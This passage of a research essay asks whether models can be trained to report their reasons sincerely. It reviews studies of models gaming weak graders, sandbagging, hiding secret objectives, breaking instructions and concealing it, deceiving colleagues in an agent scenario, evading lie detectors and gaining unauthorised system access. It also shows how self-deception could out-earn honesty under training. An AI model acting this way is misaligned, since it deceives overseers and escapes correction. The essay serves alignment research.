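|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions, yet this run moved the model towards following the grader. But the graders may have made mistakes that the model could learn, so the result doesn't show what perfect feedback would have done.

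The starting point matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behaviour gains from each batch of reinforcement learning:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is how much better than average those responses score, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. If sincere and simulated reports always earn the same reward, neither has an advantage, and the formula predicts no change in how common each is. Whichever was more common before reinforcement learning would stay more common. A developer who knew the starting shares would then know which to expect, and her training method would no longer be indifferent in Friedl and colleagues' sense. But to measure the shares she would have to tell the two kinds of report apart, and they are identical on the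 questions she can score.

Equal rewards might not keep the shares constant either. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which a trait that was never rewarded spread when it tended to occur with a rewarded quality, and declined when it tended to occur without it. Sincerity could likewise spread if sincere responses were better in other respects, or decline if confident stories tended to come with good answers.

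Harris and colleagues try to use a model's ability to simulate its evaluator. During training, their prompts describe how easily the evaluator is swayed. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an evaluator who can't be swayed. In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to judge users' answers to simple sums, and the reward favoured agreeing with the user. The model accepted 47.9% of the wrong answers after ordinary training and 21.6% after training with the descriptions. Three of the nine runs with descriptions failed to improve.

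If a model simulates an evaluator who knows the truth, it can do no better than give its own best guess, which is the honest answer. To get sincere explanations, a trainer could describe an evaluator who knows exactly what caused the model's answer. But the model would have to generalise to an evaluator it never encountered in training, and the trainer couldn't check whether it had done so for causes she can't test.

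### Applying the theorems to reasons

Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the value of a variable, such as whether the sun was shining, and leave out questions about what causes what. Christiano and colleagues also chose a plain fact about the outside world, the location of a diamond, over questions about what an AI is trying to do. The question "Why did you choose B?" is therefore outside the scope of both.

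The circularity argument can be applied to the claim "The remark changed my answer" by defining a variable $Y$ that is 1 if the model would have given a different answer without the professor's remark, and 0 otherwise. The claim is then that $Y = 1$. This works better for post-hoc explanations than for chains of thought, because the first two theorems assume that the model's report affects only its reward. A chain of thought can influence the answer, so it may change the fact it reports.

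The first theorem is less likely to apply to questions about a model's reasons than to questions about the weather. It requires evidence that settles the question, and even models that are otherwise very capable often seem to lack such evidence about why they gave an answer. A model's honest answer about its reasons can therefore differ from the true one.

The theorem about learnable mistakes also applies directly to sincerity. A trainer who assumes the remark influenced the model whenever the model agreed with it would teach the trained admission.

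Suppose instead that she labels every explanation correctly by rerunning the question. The model might learn to report what it believes about the cause, or it might learn to report what a rerun would show. In the second case it is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is an experiment rather than a person. That is less worrying, because its explanations will be true for any cause that an experiment can isolate, but they may be false for other causes. For example, if the model refused to help with a fraud because it suspected it was being tested, it could say it refused because fraud is wrong, and no rerun of the kind it trained on would show that this was false.

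Turning reasons into variables also has a drawback, because someone has to decide in advance which influences to ask about. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers think in terms of the same variables, but a model's real reason might be something people have no concept for.

### Sincerity demands no self-knowledge

One reply to the circularity argument is that sincerity requires little of a model. Friedl and colleagues observe that honesty is always attainable, even for an agent that knows very little. A model that has no idea why it chose B can say so. But a trainer who rewards only true explanations may be asking for something the model can't provide, which encourages it to guess.

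This shows that every model could be sincere, but it doesn't help the trainer recognise when one is. A model that says "I don't know why I chose B" may be sincere, or it may have learned that modest replies earn rewards. If she rewards that reply without knowing what the model believes, models that do know the reason will learn to say the same. The second premise, that she needs a judge of beliefs, is unaffected.

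### When true labels reward sincerity and when they punish it

A stronger reply is that the trainer can reward sincerity without observing the model's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues imagine a referee who earns a reward for each decision that an infallible video review confirms. His best policy is always to call what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Likewise, if a model believes there is a 70% chance that the remark made no difference, it can expect a reward of 0.7 for saying so and 0.3 for saying the opposite, so its best policy is to be sincere.

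A model can be sincere without good self-knowledge, as long as it chooses the answer it expects to be true. But training favours high-scoring text whatever the model believes. If an expert's remark changed 20 answers out of 100 and the model sincerely denied any influence every time, its reports would earn 80 points. A habit of admitting influence whenever the question is obscure and the answer matches the expert's might earn 95. In the 20 cases where the remark mattered, the trainer's labels are true, and the model still loses points for saying what it believes.

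The model might learn that experts do sway it, and its new reports would then be sincere. Or it might learn to say so while still believing they don't. Both would earn the same reward, so the trainer couldn't tell from the scores which had happened.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Split Personality Training*, when they trained an added "honest persona" to review a model's responses. They describe the core challenge as not knowing what the model was thinking. If an outsider could have written the training reviews from the response alone, the persona could succeed by simulating that outsider. They therefore gave the model each task under two prompts, one neutral and one designed to bring out a fault such as flattery. The AI that wrote the reviews saw both responses and knew which prompt had produced each.

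The paired prompts provide good evidence of influence, but not of whether the model was aware of it. Dietz and colleagues wanted to train only on faults the model knew about, because they expected other examples to teach spurious confessions. The persona learned to report most kinds of fault without training on them, but it did very badly on made-up statistics unless it was trained on them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, training it to say "I made that up" would reward a true report that the model didn't believe.

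A trainer can reduce this problem by rewarding true reports only for kinds of question where tests have shown that the model has self-knowledge. True and sincere reports should mostly coincide there. She could also ask for a probability $p$ that the remark changed the answer, and pay a reward of

$$1 - (p - Y)^2$$

A model that believes there is a 30% probability that the remark changed the answer maximises its expected reward by reporting 0.3. If the remark did change the answer, that report still gets a reward of 0.51, while a report of 0.01 gets only about 0.02. The rule therefore punishes sincere mistakes less when the model is unsure. But Friedl and colleagues point out that such rules give a model an incentive to be honest only while someone is rewarding it. The trainer wants a model that stays honest afterwards, when nobody scores its answers.

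### Using the model's internal state

The last theorem applies to training that depends only on behaviour, so it might not apply if the trainer can look inside the model. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to use the network's internals to favour the direct translator. One was to penalise computation, because a direct translator can look up what the AI has already worked out, while a human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. This fails if reproducing human reasoning takes little computation and the AI's internal state is so large that looking things up takes a lot.

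Another proposal was to penalise reporters that rely on the predicted video, since the AI must work out where the diamond is before it can predict what the camera will show. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once he has tampered with the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still undecided. A reporter that answers as early as possible would then report what people will believe.

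The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 further proposals and gives counterexamples to the main families. One family relied on the idea that a small change in the world should change an honest report only slightly. For example, a thief might put up a screen showing a film of the untouched room, working a little faster on each attempt. The direct translator reports every theft. The human simulator reports them until the thief is fast enough to put up the screen between two frames of the camera's video, then suddenly reports that all is well. Penalising sudden changes would seem to favour the translator, but the translator's reports would also change suddenly if the AI stored its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" would be a small change inside the network and a large one in the world.

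Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable models become. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that the methods would fail on real models, and a rejected method may still be useful for the models people have now.

Existing tools for detecting lies aren't yet reliable enough to fill the gap. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's replies. They scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it recognised, so guessing would score 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained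 models, but partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

Using a detector as a training signal adds another risk, which is that the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which of these happens depends mainly on how many lies the detector catches, how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and how much the model explores new responses. A detector that consistently misses one kind of lie is an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes, and a model can get full reward by telling lies of that kind.

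The circularity argument is therefore stronger for sincerity than for causal faithfulness, because no experiment as simple as deleting a line can replace the judge. But the trainer doesn't need expertise in chip design or archaeology to read a model's beliefs. She needs a method, which she lacks. If models represent beliefs about their own reasons similarly across subjects, she could develop a detector on questions where she has other evidence of what the model believes, then use it on work that nobody can follow. She would still have to check whether it worked there.

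## What happens when models are trained to report honestly

Several teams have trained models to report honestly, although nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Most of the resulting reports are about actions ("I skipped the test"), and a supervisor can check them against the record of the model's work. But when a model reports a reason ("I chose this because of the hint"), the record may not show whether the reason is true or whether the model believes it. Training that works for reports of actions therefore might not work for reports of reasons.

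### Confessions

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train GPT-5 Thinking to report its own faults. After the model answers, the system asks it for a *confession*, a report that lists everything a good answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. A second AI model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model that cheated can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

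The judge grades confessions without correct ones to compare them with, so OpenAI could add this training to any task. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers did so 25% of the time. The newsletter also warns that confessions could stop working if developers used them to train away the behaviour they reveal, because models would then benefit from hiding it.

Barak and colleagues accept that a model could fool the judge of its confessions, just as it can fool the judge of its answers, but they argue that honest confessions will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it learns to trick them. If it denies cheating, the denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. If it admits to cheating and shows how, the judge only has to check one specific claim and will probably accept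 it. The honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge's chance of accepting it is above 50%.

A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post described a case where honesty would lower a model's expected reward. Suppose the model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a true explanation and marking it as inaccurate, the model does better to confess to a few trivial faults instead. The OpenAI team replied that it was exploring more powerful judges and adding a heavy penalty for tampering that the confession leaves out. In this example, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times what the model loses when a true explanation is misunderstood, because the judge is 50 times less likely to notice the tampering than to misunderstand the explanation.

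Another objection in that discussion is that checking a model's report that nothing is wrong is as hard as checking the answer itself. The training could then produce an evaluation simulator that confesses only to what its judge would find. One suggested remedy is to plant subtle ways to cheat in the training tasks, so that developers know what a full confession would contain. But the model's honest reporting would still have to generalise to ways of cheating that nobody planted, and the model might learn to recognise the planted ones.

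OpenAI tested the basic argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The tasks asked for texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model wrote that it had labelled each sentence with a word count, but that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

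*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the original paper, reports that the trained model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. Its results for hallucinations, meaning facts the model made up, were as follows:

| | Confessed to hallucinating | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false. These figures leave out about 5% of cases. The model may have believed its false confessions, or it may have learned that confessing was the safer choice.

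### More honest or only more thorough

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether this training had made the model more honest. Nothing in the training tasks seemed to encourage false confessions, so he thought the untrained model had probably been confessing honestly already. OpenAI had found that the trained model's failures to confess came from confusion or ambiguity, not deliberate omission. Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, and Gabriel Wu, a co-author at OpenAI, reported that it hadn't deliberately left anything out either.

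If so, the improvement can't have come from the model hiding less. Marks first suspected that the model had learned what its judge liked to read. Wu replied that the evaluations used different tasks from training and a different judge prompt, which asked only whether the confession mentioned a specific kind of misbehaviour. Marks gave up that explanation and concluded that the model had probably become more thorough. Wu thought this might be right but didn't rule out that the model had also become more honest. He added that the judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which might mention more faults whether or not they were real. On some evaluations, false confessions did increase slightly.

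A later analysis by Barak and colleagues fits Marks's explanation fairly well. They compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said so and counted it as a failure, instead of saying it was unsure.

Wu pointed to the word-counting experiment as a possible counterexample. The model had learned to fool the judge without anyone telling it to, and its confessions had still improved. But the team hadn't repeated the experiment without training the confessions, so we can't tell how much that training contributed. Wu expected the confessions to be much less accurate without it, while another member of the team expected their accuracy to stay flat. Marks, who had seen unpublished results from a similar setting, thought it might even rise.

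A more thorough model may discover faults it would otherwise have missed, or disclose more of those it knows about. Wu argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That seems right if the aim is to catch mistakes. But the experiment can't show that training makes an insincere model sincere if the model wasn't insincere to begin with. The finding that the model wasn't insincere also depends on OpenAI correctly judging which omissions were deliberate, which requires knowing what the model believed.

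### Learning to admit false answers

Marks also argued that honesty training helps only if it covers situations where the model would otherwise lie. His evidence came partly from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each of which appeared twice, once with the model giving the correct answer and once with it giving a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The trainers only had to know the answers to the questions to write this data.

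In later tests, the model had a secret objective to hide while it worked through longer tasks of 20 to 150 steps. When booking travel, for example, it had to choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always did, and it almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

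In another version, the false answers were already in the conversation and the model learned only to admit that they were false. This version detected far fewer secret objectives on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of them. According to Marks, the original model already answered these follow-up questions honestly every time, so there was no dishonesty to correct. Li and colleagues found that training the model only to give the false answers reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. The full training seems to have worked by making the model less honest and correcting this at the same time.

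If Marks is right, a trainer has to find situations where her model lies, or teach it to lie, before she can train it to be honest. This is easy with school questions, but with explanations she would have to find cases where the model believes one reason and gives another.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the training labels should match the truth or the model's beliefs. They collected hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated this answer as the model's belief. A version of the model trained to call the correct answers true mostly lost the tendency to reveal secret objectives. Another version, trained to call its own wrong answers true, kept much of that tendency.

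This is the best evidence here that a trainer can teach sincerity separately from accuracy. It also supports the worry that rewarding true reports can teach a model to say things it doesn't believe. To label beliefs, the researchers needed only consistent answers to factual questions.

The secret objectives, however, were written in the model's instructions, so the model could read them when asked. It disclosed them whether or not it had managed to carry them out, so it was reporting its instructions rather than the cause of its actions. Training also reduced how often the model obeyed its developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%. This may partly explain the disclosures, since the developer's instructions told the model to keep the objective secret, though the researchers doubt that it was the main reason.

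### Honesty training on unrelated data

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar kind of training under a stricter rule. Trainers could not use labels or other information that required them to understand the situations in which they would test the model. The researchers chose this rule because honesty matters most where people can't check a model's answers.

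Researchers generated about 10,000 prompts that instruct a model to deceive people, for example by playing a car mechanic who downplays dangerous faults. They then trained models to admit to these instructions, or to a lie already told, when the user asked. Claude Sonnet 3.7, given an extra instruction to be honest, wrote the honest replies used for training. The researchers knew what the model should admit because their own prompts contained the deceptive instructions.

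Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the training in five settings, three of which involved models trained to lie about or conceal something. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when prompts also encouraged honesty. Training on other data, such as code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement wasn't only a result of further training making the models less able to lie.

The researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if they had evidence that the model knew the truth. In one setting, Claude had learned to obey instructions written in a cipher but to deny knowing about them. It also followed new instructions in the same cipher, so it must have been able to read them. In another setting, Claude tended to give wrong answers when the user seemed to have harmful intentions. The researchers used only questions that it answered correctly at least 75% of the time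 when the same user seemed harmless. Neither check would show whether Claude knows its reasons for an answer. It can't demonstrate that knowledge by obeying an instruction, and changing the user's apparent intentions might change the reasons.

### A separate channel for honesty

Marks hoped that a model could learn never to lie in one part of its output. Chains of thought sometimes seem to work a little like this. A model may write openly about cheating in its chain of thought and then hide it in its answer, because its training doesn't reward it for hiding the cheating in both places. If developers never gave the model a reason to lie in the honest part, it might say what it knows there, even if it tends to conceal it elsewhere.

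Wang and colleagues tried to create such a channel by adding a label to the user's question and training the model to reply honestly whenever the label appeared. They tried several ways to make the channel more distinct. In one, the model replied in a formal third-person style with drawings made of punctuation marks. In another, they trained the model to lie in ordinary replies to the same questions it answered honestly in the channel. None of these versions clearly did better than general honesty training. The model still sometimes lied in the honest channel, and its ordinary replies also became more honest. Training the model to be honest in general and adding the label only during testing worked best.

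Dietz and colleagues had more success with their honest persona, which they stored in an adapter that stays off until the model has finished its response. They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits invented biases of a reward model and denies doing so. The persona flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed these biases and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the persona, the model never admitted to exploiting the biases. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses flagged only 46.1% of the biased ones, so the persona was using knowledge that a reader of the text lacked.

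The model may have recognised the biases from general knowledge it acquired in training, rather than from a memory of how it wrote the response. In one variant, the researchers turned the adapter off while the model reread its response, which kept the original internal states intact. This should have made those states easier to report on, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

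It is therefore unclear whether a special channel is necessary. Marks suggested testing whether the special format of OpenAI's confessions makes any difference by asking for the same report in an ordinary follow-up question. The OpenAI team remains cautiously optimistic that the format does make a difference.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe habits that the researchers had given them. They made hundreds of altered copies of a model, including one that always chooses the cheapest home and one that mentions tidal pools whatever the topic. They then trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own habit, by minimising

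$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that gives copy $i$ its habit, and $A$ is the adapter. The loss is small when copy $i$ gives a correct description $y$ in reply to a question $x$, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. The same adapter has to work for every copy, so it can't succeed by storing one description. A second stage of training trained the adapter to produce accurate descriptions rather than invented ones.

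The researchers tested it on AuditBench, which contains 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the habit 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next best tool. The researchers also used the adapter on nine models they had trained to answer harmful requests in code, imitating an attack in which a customer secretly retrains a developer's model. In 57.8% of attempts, one of five guesses based on the adapter's reports was correct, though the reports never mentioned the code.

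In separate tests on three Qwen models with the adapter, the smallest described its habits correctly 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%. Without it, all three scored below 10%. On one of the models, a much smaller adapter that changed only one layer performed over two-thirds as well as the full adapter. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the models already had the information and needed only a little help to express it.

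However, the adapter often makes models claim habits they don't have, usually ones from the adapter's training data. The training labels also describe the habits the researchers planted, whether or not the model knew about them, so the training is closer to teaching causal faithfulness than sincerity. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense.

### How much of the evidence concerns reasons

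The five methods require different information from the trainer, and only some of them produce reports that come close to giving reasons:

| Method | What the trainer has to know | What the model mainly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions | No correct labels, but a judge must be able to check the report | Broken rules and failed instructions |
| Admitting false answers | Which answers are false, and ideally what the model believes | Objectives written in its prompt |
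| Honesty training on unrelated data | Which deceptive instructions or lies the training examples contain | Facts, hidden instructions and goals |
| Honest persona | Whether a response was faulty and whether the model was aware of this | Faults, sometimes with reasons |
| Introspection adapters | Which habit each training model has | General habits |

The clearest result about reasons comes from a test of whether OpenAI's model admits to *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose. The model reads that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. After confession training, it gave fewer full confessions than before. In most of the failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the threshold.

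Discussing the result, a member of the OpenAI team agreed that confessions were better at revealing what a model had done than why. Finding out why would generally require rerunning the prompt without the threat. The team member added that the result also depends on whether the test counts the wrong answers or the motive behind them as the bad behaviour. But the score fell during training, so a model that learns to admit its actions may not also become more open about its reasons.

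OpenAI also tried using confessions to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, an AI monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues weren't surprised, because they had trained the model to report wrongdoing, not what influenced its answers. They also note that a model might confess honestly to everything its developers ask about and still leave out something they didn't know to ask about.

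Wang and colleagues' hidden-goal setting comes closer to testing whether a model reports its reasons honestly. The model had learned to satisfy a reward model's made-up preferences, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to give a false explanation when asked why. Honesty training made less progress here than in the other settings, reaching 36% honesty compared with 10% for prompting. When asked four times with an honesty prompt, the original model gave at least one honest reply about as often as the best method produced one in a single attempt. The researchers weren't sure how well the model knew its own goal, so some of its remaining denials may have been sincere.

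The introspection adapter showed a similar gap on another version of this model. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. But even when it correctly reported a bias, such as adding chocolate to recipes, it never reported the goal behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

The honest persona did give such reasons. In one review, it explained that it had included a detail "because my reward model favors responses that mention country populations". But Dietz and colleagues' accuracy figures only measure whether the persona correctly passed or failed each response, not how often its stated reasons were the real ones. In this case, the persona may have noticed the population figure and recalled that it had such a bias, which would be a good inference about the cause but not a grounded report of it.

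There is a lot of evidence that training can make models report their actions, instructions and habits more honestly, but little evidence on whether it does the same for their reasons, and that evidence is mixed. None of these studies established what a model believed had caused a particular answer and then checked whether training made the model report that belief.

### Whether sincerity is easier to train

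Training a model to be sincere about its reasons may not require any labels for those reasons, which would be an advantage over training for causal faithfulness. Labeling what a model believes about its reasons is harder than getting counterfactual labels for causal faithfulness, but Li and colleagues' results suggest an alternative. A trainer could teach the model to say what it believes about school subjects, where she can establish its beliefs from consistent answers, and hope that it becomes sincere about its reasons too. This works only if the model treats beliefs about itself much as it treats beliefs about chemistry or history, which nobody has shown.

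Sincerity also requires less of the model, since a model that doesn't know its reasons can say so. But that means training for sincerity alone may not produce much useful information. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models read an abstract description of a situation and reported how they would behave in it. Their reports barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Asking them which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, perhaps because they no longer had to admit to anything directly. So honesty training might get models to share some knowledge they are reluctant to express, but they may not have much of that knowledge.

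Honesty training seems to generalise better than training models to disclose what influenced their answers, but the two tests weren't equally hard. Training on school questions led GPT-4.1 to reveal secret objectives in long and very different tasks. Hase and Potts trained models to disclose cues that supported an answer, which barely helped them disclose cues against one. However, GPT-4.1 could read its objective in the prompt, while Hase and Potts's models had to recognise what had influenced them. Honesty training had a much weaker effect in Wang and colleagues' study, where it depended on a model's knowledge of its own goals.

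The hardest part of training a model to be sincere is checking whether the training has worked. A trainer can check faithfulness by removing a hint, but to check sincerity she has to establish what the model believes, and counting confessions is a poor substitute. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. Cooney and colleagues call these confessions false, but Llama may sometimes invent citations, as many models do. Even if it does, that wouldn't show whether Llama believes what it confesses.

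Sincerity about actions and instructions therefore seems fairly easy to train, at least when the model knows the facts and the trainer can find cases where it lies about them. Sincerity about reasons may be easier to attempt than faithfulness, because the labels can come from other subjects and the model needs less self-knowledge. But it is harder to confirm, and it has not been proven easier to train. A useful test would train a model as Li and colleagues did, then ask both the original and trained models about the professor's remark in separate copies of the same conversation, some neutral and some with pressure to deny the influence. If the original model admitted the influence only in the neutral copies and the trained model admitted it in both, that would be good evidence that sincerity can spread from school questions to reasons.

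## Whether sincerity about reasons is enough for safety

Suppose that test succeeded, and a developer had a model that always told people what it believed about its own reasons. It would still be wrong about itself sometimes. But a supervisor who mainly fears sabotage may not care whether the model knows how much a professor's remark swayed it. She wants to know whether it is working against her, and a model that is working against her would presumably know that. The argument that sincerity is enough has three premises:

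1. When a model does something really dangerous, such as deceiving people or sabotaging their work, it knows its reasons.
2. A sincere model would state those reasons if someone asked.
3. Supervisors ask the right questions and act on the answers.

If all three are true, a sincere model couldn't keep a dangerous plan secret, and its other mistakes about itself would matter much less.

### Whether dangerous models know their reasons

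To deceive someone deliberately, a model has to keep track of what is true and what the other person believes. If its plan has many steps, it also needs some way to carry its aim from one step to the next. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case where the model's reasons were plainly available. After a tool gave an unexpected response, Gemini 3 wrote in its chain of thought that its instructions contained a rule it could obey by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about what evaluators could observe. A sincere answer to "Did you follow your instructions?" would have revealed the violation.

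But a model can cause harm without planning to. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses an Anthropic paper that measured how consistent models' answers are across repeated attempts at the same problem. The models' errors became less consistent as the tasks got harder. The paper predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, many failures will have no hidden reason for a sincere model to report. Kinne objects that the method needs benchmark questions with known answers, so its results may not apply to open-ended work. That seems right, so it is still unclear how much of the danger comes from accidents rather than plans.

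A model may also have a dangerous tendency without knowing what triggers it. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. If Hacker Opus doesn't know that the grader makes this difference, it could sincerely explain that it was doing what the task required. Its supervisor wouldn't learn that it would have refused the same request without a grader.

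### Agents that argue their doubts away

A model might also know its reasons at first and then lose sight of them. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied AI agents that assign work on behalf of employees at a simulated company. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have to take different tasks, one of which involves working with their colleague Bob. In private messages, both refuse to work with him because of repeated harassment and want to keep this secret. The agents can read these messages but are instructed not to reveal what employees have shared in private. Both women are much better prepared for Bob's task, and another agent keeps asking for "the actual obstacle". An agent therefore can't give the real reason, keep the secret and get its employee what she wants all at once.

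The researchers ran 140 such agents, using seven models with public weights. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

- 41 made false claims, for example that their employee was well suited to the other task.
- 66 others made no specific false claim but misled their colleagues, typically by presenting a true consideration as the real reason.
- 28 did neither, mostly because they declined to explain.

Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had recognised in their chain of thought that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 argued themselves out of this doubt before making the claim, and 12 of the 18 came to treat the claim as true. Carol's agent, for instance, first reasoned that calling her "strong" for the other task would contradict the evidence, then concluded that doing so was "not a lie". For most of the false claims, the agent started from something true, such as a project the employee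 had really worked on, and drew a conclusion that other messages contradicted.

These agents talked themselves out of a fact about their employee's skills, but they may still have known their own reasons. An agent that now believes Carol suits the other task can still know that it wants that task in order to avoid Bob. If it gives her skills as its reason, it is insincere, even though it believes what it says about her skills. It would be sincere only if it had also come to believe that her skills were its reason, and the study doesn't measure that belief. The written reasoning may not show what the agents believe about her skills either, since an agent can write "not a lie" without being convinced.

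The results come from one scenario with an unusually sympathetic motive. The researchers also tested two commercial models, which made false claims less often (4 of 20 agents for Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol). They couldn't read those models' raw chains of thought, so they couldn't check whether the models had argued away any doubts.

Anthropic suspects that motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion one wants, contributed to real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents to poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Taraz and colleagues mention a similar report from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents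 kept reasoning that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. An agent that had convinced itself it was in a simulation could sincerely say that it had attacked a practice target.

### Whether rewarding sincerity could teach self-deception

Training could make this problem worse if self-deception earned more reward than honesty. Suppose a programming test has a flaw, and a model that exploits the flaw gets 10 points. The developer subtracts 6 points if the model admits exploiting it. She also has a lie detector that catches nine lies out of ten, and she subtracts 8 points for each lie it catches. The model can pass the test properly only 30% of the time.

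| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Exploits the flaw and admits it | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Exploits the flaw and lies about it | 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Tries to solve the problem properly | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Exploits the flaw, believes this was legitimate and says so | 10 |

The model in the last row isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't catch it. Improving the detector would lower the reward for lying to 2 but leave the reward for self-deception at 10. Training would then favour any habit of reasoning that turned "I exploited a flaw" into "I found an efficient solution".

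The advantage comes from the penalty for admitting the exploit. If admissions aren't penalized, as in OpenAI's training of confessions, a model that admits the exploit also gets 10 points, and the developer can use the admission to repair the test. She could also subtract points whenever she finds an exploit herself, whatever the model believes about it. The danger is greatest when the model's own report is her only way of learning about the exploit.

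The closest evidence comes from a variant of the study by Taraz and colleagues that gave 100 agents the added instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf". About as many agents made false claims with the instruction (30) as without it (28), but the number that did so without first acknowledging that the claims were false rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues suggest that the instruction made agents skip the doubt instead of making them honest. With so few agents, the increase could be due to chance. The experiment also changed a prompt rather than training the models.

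Researchers could test the idea by rewarding sincere reports in one training run but not in another, then comparing how often the models deceive themselves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and it could be applied to self-deception. But researchers would first have to recognise self-deception in individual responses. That is feasible while models write down their doubts before dismissing them, but much harder if training removes the doubts from the text.

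### Whether a sincere model tells everything

The second premise requires full disclosure as well as sincerity, because a sincere model can decline to give its reasons. In Taraz and colleagues' study, most of the 28 agents that misled nobody declined to give theirs.

When agents were told to keep information confidential, fewer disclosed the real reason and more deceived someone. Without such an instruction, 71% of the agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, compared with 29% under the ordinary instruction and 1% under a strict one. The share that deceived nobody fell from 38% to about 20% under either instruction. Some agents that could no longer give the real reason apparently gave a misleading one instead of saying that they couldn't answer. A developer who tells a model to keep secrets may need to train it to refuse openly.

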